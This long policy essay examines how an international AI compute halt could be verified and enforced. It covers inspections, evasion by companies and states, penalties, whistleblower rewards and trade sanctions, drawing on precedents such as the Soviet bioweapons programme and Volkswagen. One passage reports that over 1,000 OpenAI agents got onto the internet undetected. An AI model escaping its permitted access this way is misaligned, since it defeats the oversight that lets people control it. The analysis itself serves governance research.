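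Inspectors have to visit at short notice. In 2025 testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cited smugglers who had learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines, which would have fooled an inspector who only read the labels.

A chip in the right place can still do forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs everything its chips do and inspectors verify enough of the log to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, or 72 million chip-hours a month, and inspectors can verify 95% of them. The other 3.6 million a month would take about 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only six days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24. Inspections that are adequate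 for a loose limit could therefore be nearly useless for a strict one.

To check the log, inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Neither government would hand its code to the other, so they would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for one component of such a system, a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can check it later. The device would not help them find a cluster that nobody had declared.

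Electricity meters are simpler, and the owner can't alter their readings by tampering with the chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much secret work a meter would miss, using Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy a calculation needs depends on the numbers and their format. The operator controls both, so it can do its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for secret work. In the experiments, this let an operator hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity.

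Under the tightest additional restrictions, including repeating the declared work, the most an operator could hide fell sharply, to about 6% of the site's computing capacity. If the same figure held for a data centre with a million H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days.

An alternative is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is especially promising. Chips within a group of 128 could exchange data freely, but the links between groups would be fast enough to answer users' questions and too slow to train a large model across groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

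### How ready the methods are

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified site for checking the results. They deliberately assumed a difficult case, with rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites.

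They were less confident about a system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies, which they rated a "maybe" after the same five years. Buterin's emergency brake would benefit from such a system.

Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods need years of research, but argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. If a device can't show what a chip is doing, an inspector can stand next to the chip. One of the methods is a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. They estimate that engineers could design and test this processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Governments could therefore start a halt with intrusive inspections and relax them as the devices became available.

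Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a site like New Carlisle, which cost $35 billion, that would be $35 million to $350 million.

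Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because an inspector who can tell that a military data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn what it is doing. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each improvement in verification can make another problem worse. More access exposes strategic information, limits on access leave doubt, and domestic opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because it reveals more about permitted activities as well as forbidden ones.

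### People who know

A secret project also needs people, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because both have strong precedents and can reveal many kinds of breach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, treats covert projects as a separate target from declared laboratories. Human sources are particularly important for detecting research, which may leave little for a satellite to photograph. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that even training spread across many small sites could stay secret.

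Suppose each person on a project has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given month, independently of the others. Then h, the chance that at least one of them exposes it that month, is about 26% with 300 people, 10% with 100, and 2% with 20. AI that can do much of the research would therefore make a project harder to detect, because fewer people would have to know about it. A government can also make each person less likely to talk, for example by keeping staff at a closed site or threatening their families.

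Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without waiting for someone to volunteer information. But they may be reluctant to show their evidence to other governments, because this could expose the source. An agency might find a breach in time but still take months to convince anyone else.

### Chips hidden before the count

Each government would suspect the other of having hidden chips before the halt began. Neither could easily prove that it hadn't, because a complete declaration of chips looks the same as one that leaves some out.

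Smuggling makes this harder in China's case. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled, and smuggled chips are the least likely to have good records. If China had honestly declared 2 million H100-equivalents then, American analysts still could not have ruled out another 800,000, because the upper estimate was 2.8 million.

China has reason for suspicion too, because the United States has far more chips to hide. If each country could conceal 1.5% of its present stock, China could hide about 75,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 540,000, so the same margin of error would reassure China less than it would the United States.

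The figure of 1.5% comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that investigators could trace the other 98.5% of existing chips. The plan assumes that a country will hide everything it can, and the group estimates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. This approach is useful because neither side has to believe the other's declaration.

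The answer is probably too optimistic unless research on algorithms also slows greatly. Today, 1.5% of the world's compute is about 750,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms improved threefold each year for a decade, those chips could do 59,000 times as much.

Inspections that find nothing can gradually reduce suspicion, but only if they could have found a secret project. Suppose Washington starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Beijing is running one. After a year without a discovery, it should lower its estimate to 44% if h is 2%, 22% if h is 10%, or about 1% if h is 30%. In the earlier assurance game, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% needed to be 63% confident that its rival was complying, and one that put it at 12% needed to be 81% confident. A year of inspections that found nothing at h = 10% would bring confidence to 78%, which is enough for the first government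 but not quite enough for the second.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a large breach can last when nobody inspects. The treaty, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. The treaty had no inspectors, but a member that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

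After signing the Biological Weapons Convention but before it took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did some real medical work. Behind this cover, and in separate military laboratories, the government expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of people, who developed and produced agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the equipment could also have made vaccines, so photographs of the buildings were weak evidence of weapons work.

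In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in March 1980, but it couldn't prove its suspicions, and some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible for years.

The decisive evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials raised the programme privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied making weapons. In 1992 another senior official, Ken Alibek, left for the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

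Pasechnik defected about 175 months after the convention took effect. If the monthly chance of discovery had been 10%, the programme would have had about a one-in-100-million chance of staying secret that long. One discovery in 175 months suggests a monthly rate closer to 0.6%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single case, and American officials had suspected a breach for years.

A compute halt would start with better detection tools than the ban on biological weapons had, because AI chips come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity, while a laboratory can grow its own bacteria. But inspectors would have to find a secret AI project before it finished, a deadline they did not face with the Soviet weapons programme. At a monthly detection rate of 0.6%, an AI project with a breakout time of two years would have about an 87% chance of finishing undetected.

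Suspicion also helped keep the Soviet programme going. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials believed it was secretly continuing its own programme. Alibek later said he had believed this himself until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to further visits to one another's facilities. The visits stopped within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

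## How companies could evade a halt their government has joined

A government that joins a halt has to make its own companies obey it. In the United States, much of that work would involve five firms. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. All five publish audited accounts and own enormous buildings they can't move. They also rent chips to other developers, as Amazon does to Anthropic, so ordering these five to stop would also stop many other companies.

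Concentration also gives the companies political weight. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property, which it must pay for. At their price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying the five companies' chips would cost about $440 billion. The true figure would be lower, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but the government might still prefer granting exemptions to paying it. Some AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, but even a company that favors a general slowdown can profit if it keeps going while the others slow down.

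Even if the five companies shut down almost all their chips, the remainder could be enough for a large training run. They owned an average of 2.8 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025. If one of them secretly kept 1% of that average running, it would have about 28,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. It could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day.

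### Routes around the rules

A company can disguise forbidden work in a declared data centre as permitted work. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, and some of these may exceed 10^24 FLOP. A developer could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, or lobby for a broad definition of "medical".

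Scher and colleagues try to leave companies little room for evasion in their draft agreement. Inspectors would check the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved techniques, and could ask for copies of the model during training. A company couldn't make a run count as smaller by using less precise arithmetic. Any unauthorised run above the draft's limits would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company couldn't defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a company couldn't report chips as broken and keep using them.

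A company could also move the work to a country that has not joined the halt. Under the MIRI draft, it would need approval and 14 days' notice to transfer chips, but it could send code and staff abroad much more easily. A company might also rent computing power through intermediaries, so that one large customer looks like several small ones. The data centre's owner could readily notice this, because chips training the same model have to exchange data, but it earns money from the rental and may prefer not to look. Making the owner liable for its customers' breaches would give it a reason to check who they are.

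A company with defence contracts could ask for a military exemption. The draft's rule on declaring chip clusters covers all those in a state's jurisdiction, with no exception for the armed forces. If a government granted an exemption anyway, secrecy laws would keep inspectors out and could send an employee to prison for reporting the project.

### Many small sites instead of one large one

The remaining route is to split a training run among sites too small to require registration. The MIRI draft's original definition of a "covered chip cluster" already made this illegal. It applied the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to chips in different places if they worked on the same job or were connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. But inspectors who found one site would see only a legal number of chips, and the owner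 could deny that the site was part of a network.

In April 2026 MIRI published a study of this loophole. In distributed training, each small group of machines, or node, works on a different part of the training data and shares its corrections to the model with the others. MIRI simulated how well this would work over the internet and then added a second limit to the definition. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

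Memory matters because a node has to store the model, or its part of the model, while training it. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast as the H100 but can have as much memory. The old definition therefore allowed about 50 A100s in an unregistered node, while the new one, which also limits memory, allows 16. MIRI finds that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and multiplies the number of nodes needed by five.

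The extra cost alone wouldn't deter a rich company. Eight thousand H100s cost about $250 million at 2025 prices, while Amazon's New Carlisle site cost $35 billion. The extra nodes are a bigger obstacle because people have to install and repair them, and any of those people could report the network. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of nodes. If the new limit raises the number from 4,000 to 20,000 and each technician looks after 20 nodes, the company needs 1,000 technicians instead of 200. If each technician has a 0.1% chance per month of reporting the network, the chance that someone reports it within six months rises from about 70% to above 99%.

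These numbers assume the technicians understand what they are installing, and many might not. MIRI's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried. If engineers learned to train models with less memory or less communication, the limit would have to fall.

### When a fine is just a cost

A company that cares only about money has reason to evade a halt when the expected profit exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The European Union's AI Act suggests what size of fine governments now consider severe. It allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

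With fines capped at 3% of turnover, a company that expects to gain 10% of its turnover from evasion would still come out ahead by 7% if regulators caught it every time. If its turnover were $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's in 2025, it would gain $40 billion and pay $12 billion in fines. If regulators caught only half of such breaches, the maximum fine would deter a company only from breaches worth less than 1.5% of turnover.

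Courts can also take back the profit, so a smaller fine is enough to deter a company. The table shows the smallest fine that would deter one expecting to gain 10% of its turnover.

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed if the company keeps the profit | Fine needed if it loses the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% of turnover | None |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

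Turnover is a poor basis for fining a young AI company, which may have billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales. The EU could fine such a company at most €15 million, which is 0.75% of its funds if it has raised €2 billion. A company close to bankruptcy is even harder to deter, because a breakthrough might save it and a fine can take only what it has left.

Like a state racing to superintelligence, a company might expect to be beyond punishment by the time it was fined, and nobody would collect a fine after a catastrophe. For training runs that could be dangerous, a penalty therefore has to stop the work as well as punish the company.

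### Shutdown, seizure and prison

A bill now before the US Congress would go much further than fines. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI draft's limit, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would later need a charter to build or sell such systems.

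Companies that broke or tried to circumvent the bill's rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means the state dissolves the company. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

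Dissolution would be a powerful deterrent if managers believed the threat. For a company worth five times its annual turnover that could gain 10% of turnover by cheating, a 2% chance of dissolution is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. But managers may doubt the threat because a government might hesitate to close one of the largest AI companies, whose computers are rented by hospitals, banks and government departments and whose shares are owned by pension funds. If a small breach carries the same penalty as a large one, a company that has already broken the rules has little reason to stop.

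A regulator can seize chips or cut off a data centre's power without destroying the company. This stops the forbidden work immediately, and a government is more likely to do it because it needn't harm the company's other customers. But it is a weak punishment for a company that has already finished training, since copies of the model may be stored elsewhere. A government that keeps the seized chips could also use them to break the halt itself, so other members would want inspectors to take custody of them.

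The threat of prison matters most for people whom a company needs but who would gain little from its success. A chief executive who expects to control the most valuable technology in history might risk 20 years in prison, but a salaried engineer has much less reason to, and a secret project needs many engineers. The company can sometimes pay its employees' fines, but they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

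Lawmakers must also decide what state of mind makes a violation criminal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. One reason to punish recklessness is that managers could otherwise escape liability by avoiding learning what their staff or AI systems were doing. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had found a way onto the internet in July. A law limited to deliberate breaches might not cover a company that had failed to supervise such agents.

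Reason's stronger objection is to the bill's definitions. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say that today's models can already automate AI research. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also defines superintelligence to include a system that someone could easily modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Broad definitions make it harder for a company to escape the ban by relabelling a model or keeping it just below a limit. But if most leading developers are breaking the law from the first day, prosecutors have to choose whom to charge, and companies will compete for their favour. A limit on training FLOP is easier to apply evenly, although it is a weaker measure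 of what a model can do.

### How companies get caught

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how long a large company can deceive inspectors who rely on a predictable test. The company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of several cars on ordinary roads, for a nonprofit that hoped to show that diesel cars in the United States were clean. Their report, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

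Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its diesel cars' high emissions for more than a year. It admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models and an employee told them about the software against his managers' instructions. By then it had been selling the cars in the United States for about seven years, while a secret AI project might need only a few months.

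The fraud eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, about a seventh of its revenue in 2015. American courts sent an engineer to prison for 40 months and a manager for seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Executives would take the threat of prison seriously only if the countries in a halt agreed to extradite offenders or try them at home.

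Chip smuggling leaves a different kind of evidence, because smugglers have to move goods and money between several companies, and each transfer creates a record or a witness. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors described false shipping papers, counterfeit labels and more than $50 million in payments from China.

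A company that misuses chips it already owns needs no shipment or foreign payment. Its position is closer to Volkswagen's, so inspectors should choose which work to check and when, and outsiders should be free to make their own measurements. Neither case shows how often companies cheat successfully, because the public hears only about those that get caught.

### The government that looks away

All of these penalties depend on a government that wants to enforce them. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and have it enforced by independent national regulators, who could stop training runs, prosecute individuals, dissolve companies and auction off their assets.

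Regulators in China don't have that independence because they answer to the political leadership, which may want a company to succeed. The government can restrain companies when it wants to. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, reportedly on Xi's orders. An AI company could expect strict enforcement while the leadership supported the halt, and much weaker enforcement if the leadership changed its mind. That could happen once China makes enough advanced chips to have less to fear from foreign penalties.

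Chinese local officials may not want to enforce a rule even when Beijing does. They have long earned promotion through economic growth, and a successful AI company brings investment and prestige to its region. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Provincial officials could similarly protect an AI company by warning it about inspections or helping to write its safety reports, even if Beijing had not decided to break the halt.

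The United States has a similar problem. The head of the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet member whom the president could dismiss. A president who considered an AI company essential to national security could tell the department to leave it alone.

A halt can still work where regulators lack independence if outsiders can check what the regulators do. China's civil nuclear industry already accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who work alongside Chinese authorities that report to Party-led ministries. The MIRI draft likewise relies on foreign inspectors, and suggests that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. It also allows inspections at a day's notice when there is credible evidence of a breach. These time limits would leave a local official little time to help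 a company hide anything.

Foreign inspectors can't arrest anyone, so a government's response to their evidence is the best test of whether it is complicit. The draft obliges a state that discovers a forbidden training run to report and stop it. A government that halts the run within days and prosecutes the managers probably didn't approve of it. If the chips are still running a month later, other members have good reason to treat the state as a defector, even if it keeps blaming the company.

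### Rewards for informers and duties that follow staff abroad

Employees may be the only people who know what a cluster is really used for. The MIRI draft would give them confidential ways to report a breach, protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum in another country. Asylum is particularly important when the government is protecting the company, because the officials who receive a report at home may be complicit in the breach.

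It also promises incentives, which could include money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same share of a $12 billion fine would be $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion. Suppose 100 people know about a secret project. If rewards raise each person's monthly chance of reporting it from 0.1% to 0.5%, the project's monthly chance of exposure rises from 10% to 39%.

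Rewards for informers would be harder to make work at AI companies, because these companies often pay their staff partly in shares. A researcher with $20 million in shares would lose most of that money if her report led to the company's dissolution, so a reward of $1 million wouldn't persuade her. A dissolved company may also have no money left for a reward, so governments would need to guarantee payment from a separate fund. The amount should not depend only on the size of the fine, or an informer might wait for the breach to grow before reporting it.

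Other staff may leave for a country outside the halt, and the MIRI draft is meant to keep them legally bound after they move. Its ban on assisting forbidden research abroad applies to companies and individuals, and covers funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying equipment. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a country that has not joined. The draft would also place auditors inside selected organisations and have officials interview researchers, partly to discourage secret moves abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could plausibly keep track of many of them.

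A recent precedent is the US rule of October 2022 that required Americans, wherever they lived, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and some American staff left Chinese chip companies. Most of them had homes, families or careers they didn't want to lose.

The duty would have less effect on a researcher who was willing never to return home, or who was already a citizen of the non-party. It could also deter a researcher who had second thoughts from going home or contacting an inspector, because either would mean admitting a crime. Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing cartels, and many offer immunity to the first member that confesses. Parties to the halt could offer the same to researchers abroad, with the most generous terms for whoever reported a project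 first.

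## Rewards and trade penalties for holdouts

A government that never joined the halt doesn't break a promise by running its chips, and no court can fine it. To stop it without force, the members have to make joining more attractive than staying out, by rewarding members, penalising outsiders, or both.

### What it takes to change a decision

A small state with no chance of building superintelligence might still earn $2 billion a year by staying out of the halt, mostly by hosting companies that can't operate elsewhere. Either a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out would persuade it to join if the amount were more than $2 billion a year.

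Rewards can cost the coalition more than penalties because it has to pay every state that joins, including those that would have joined for nothing. Rewarding 20 states costs $50 billion a year, while threatening them with a penalty costs nothing if all 20 believe the threat and join.

If a state stays out despite the threat of trade penalties, the members must hurt their own trade to carry out the threat. Suppose the penalty would cost them $1 billion a year and they value the state's membership at $5 billion. Looking at this state alone, the penalty is worth imposing only if it has more than a one-in-five chance of bringing the state in. The state can make the same calculation and may doubt that the members will follow through. If it sees only an even chance of a $2.5 billion penalty, it expects to lose $1.25 billion by staying out, and it will stay out if joining would cost it more than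 that.

A government may drop a penalty when it needs the holdout's help with something else, as the United States did over Pakistan's nuclear programme. It cut off aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building a uranium-enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. By 1981 it was offering Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. Pakistan kept enriching uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

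### What members could offer

MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Wealthy members would also give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues adds security as a possible benefit.

Supervised compute is a better reward than cash because the coalition can withdraw it if a state later cheats. It also gives the state less reason to buy chips of its own. But this reward depends on a ban that covers only training, since a full shutdown would leave the coalition with very little compute to share.

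The country in second place in AI would want more than that. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, an American company is building AI that can automate almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments agree to slow it down, with most of the monitoring in the United States. China might then receive the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of American growth. This would ease China's fear of being permanently second, but it would also shrink the lead the United States would have if the halt collapsed.

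Security guarantees are harder to make credible. A state that gives up its AI programme has to believe that a stronger state won't use AI against it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. But training sometimes fails to produce the specified behaviour, and governments still lack good ways to verify each other's claims about how their systems behave. In the best-known precedent, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014.

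### What members could withhold

The simplest penalty MIRI lists is a ban on importing AI services from countries that haven't joined the halt. MIRI also lists limits on raw materials for AI hardware, wider trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans. It points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both. If those two led the halt together, few other governments could withstand losing access to both markets.

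Financial sanctions can reach a country that trades little with the United States, because banks everywhere need dollars and fear losing access to them. Visa bans are easy to impose, but a broad ban could backfire because it would keep the holdout's best researchers at home, and the coalition would like them to leave.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, is the most encouraging precedent for trade penalties against holdouts. From 1990 its members banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties, and they later banned exports to them. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing its customers and suppliers. In 1990 members also set up a fund of $160 million over three years to help developing countries, and agreed to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992, and every member of the United Nations has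 since ratified the treaty.

The ozone treaty was easier to make work than an AI halt would be. Substitutes for the chemicals were already being developed, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. The trade ban also did members little harm, because they were already learning to do without the chemicals that outsiders sold. By contrast, a holdout's AI services would become more tempting every year as its models improved. Members under a full shutdown would have no AI of their own, and anyone with an internet connection could try to get round a ban on the holdout's services.

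### The tariffs needed for a climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calculates how large a trade penalty is needed to bring most of the world into a climate agreement. Club members adopt a minimum price per ton of carbon dioxide emitted and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%.

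No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a modest carbon price, a small tariff brought in nearly every region, but at the highest carbon price even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All the possible gains at a 3% tariff |
| $25 | 18% | All the possible gains at a 3% tariff |
| $50 | 36% | Nearly all the possible gains at a 5% tariff |
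| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest tariffs |

At $100, most countries prefer to pay the tariff. The club then has few members, so outsiders face tariffs in only a few markets and have even less reason to join.

Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a $25 club that all other rich countries have joined. If the club charges outsiders no tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders. Without the gain from those tariffs, joining would still be better than staying out, but by only $7.4 billion.

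In this model, small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so the club can easily carry out its threat to impose them on outsiders. This result depends on the assumption that outsiders never retaliate, which is unrealistic for China.

A small state with few chips would give up little by joining an AI halt, much as it would by joining Nordhaus's $25 club, so a mild trade penalty could be enough to persuade it. A state that might win the race would have to give up its whole frontier programme, which is far more than even the $100 club demanded. Nordhaus's results therefore support using trade penalties to bring many small states into a coalition, but they offer little hope of persuading the one or two states that matter most.

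### How often sanctions work

In the 2007 edition of the best-known count of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged 34% of 204 cases since the First World War at least partly successful. The rate was about 50% when the sanctioning countries wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% when they wanted to weaken the target's military power. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of those successes. He rejected the others because force had settled the matter, the target had not really conceded, or the case did not qualify for some other reason.

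Both counts leave out threats that worked without being carried out. In 1976, South Korea gave up buying a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its loans and its alliance. Nicholas Miller, who studied nuclear sanctions in 2014, concluded that they succeed mainly by deterring states that depend on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme. The states that go ahead anyway tend to have little American trade or aid to lose, so most of the sanctions that are imposed fail. For an AI halt, this suggests making the threat before a country has built up its AI programme.

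North Korea is the clearest failure. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted eight years, then collapsed when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. Nobody finished the reactors. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

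The harshest sanctions came only after that, in 2016 and 2017, when the United Nations Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal and textiles. Exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by about 4% in 2018. North Korea offered to close its main nuclear site in exchange for sanctions relief, but the talks failed in 2019, and by 2025 it had about 50 warheads.

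MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea's poverty may help deter other countries, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and MIRI itself believes that even one superintelligence would be too many. Sanctions may work better against AI development. North Korea could mine its own uranium, but very few states could make their own AI chips, so sanctions that keep chips out could work without changing a government's mind.

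### The proposal to throttle trade with China

Trade penalties are easiest to use when the United States and China impose them together on another country. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose that the two countries use them against each other. Their article appeared in October 2026, soon after the AI companies called for a slowdown.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries.

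The earlier game between two states shows why a halt might need the threat of a trade penalty as well as fair terms. In that game, a government that put the risk at 12% refused a halt that would leave it 0.3 worse off, because it expected to lose only 0.2 by running alone. It would halt if it faced a trade penalty of more than 0.1, or if the terms improved by the same amount. A smaller penalty combined with a smaller improvement in terms would also work, provided they added up to more than 0.1.

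A mutual halt has to involve more than the United States and China stopping on the same day, because that would preserve the American lead. The United States would probably have to offer China something like the older models in Scher and Thiergart's scenario, or let it catch up before both stopped.

The threat of trade penalties also has to come with a promise to spare China if it complies. China gains nothing by complying if it expects Washington to restrict its trade anyway, and if it sees an even chance of that, the threat gives it only half as much reason to comply. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. It argues for keeping the talks separate from the economic contest because "existential risks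 can't become bargaining chips". Iran's experience supports the suspicion that Washington might penalise a country that complies. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and Trump restored the sanctions in 2018 even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

Keeping trade out of the talks also has a drawback. China agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches but is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. If that is right, talks without pressure would produce more easy agreements like the one on nuclear launches. Goldstein and Salib's case is strongest here, because a government that rejects every limit has to be made to lose something by refusing.

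### China's answer in rare earths

China can restrict trade as well. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes more than 90% of the magnets. Cars, missiles and fighter jets need these magnets. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to stop a Chicago factory for lack of magnets, and by June the US and Chinese governments had negotiated a truce.

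China announced wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year in a deal with Trump. China can also hurt American exporters by buying elsewhere. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* cites a Reuters report from that autumn that American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars of soybean sales to China.

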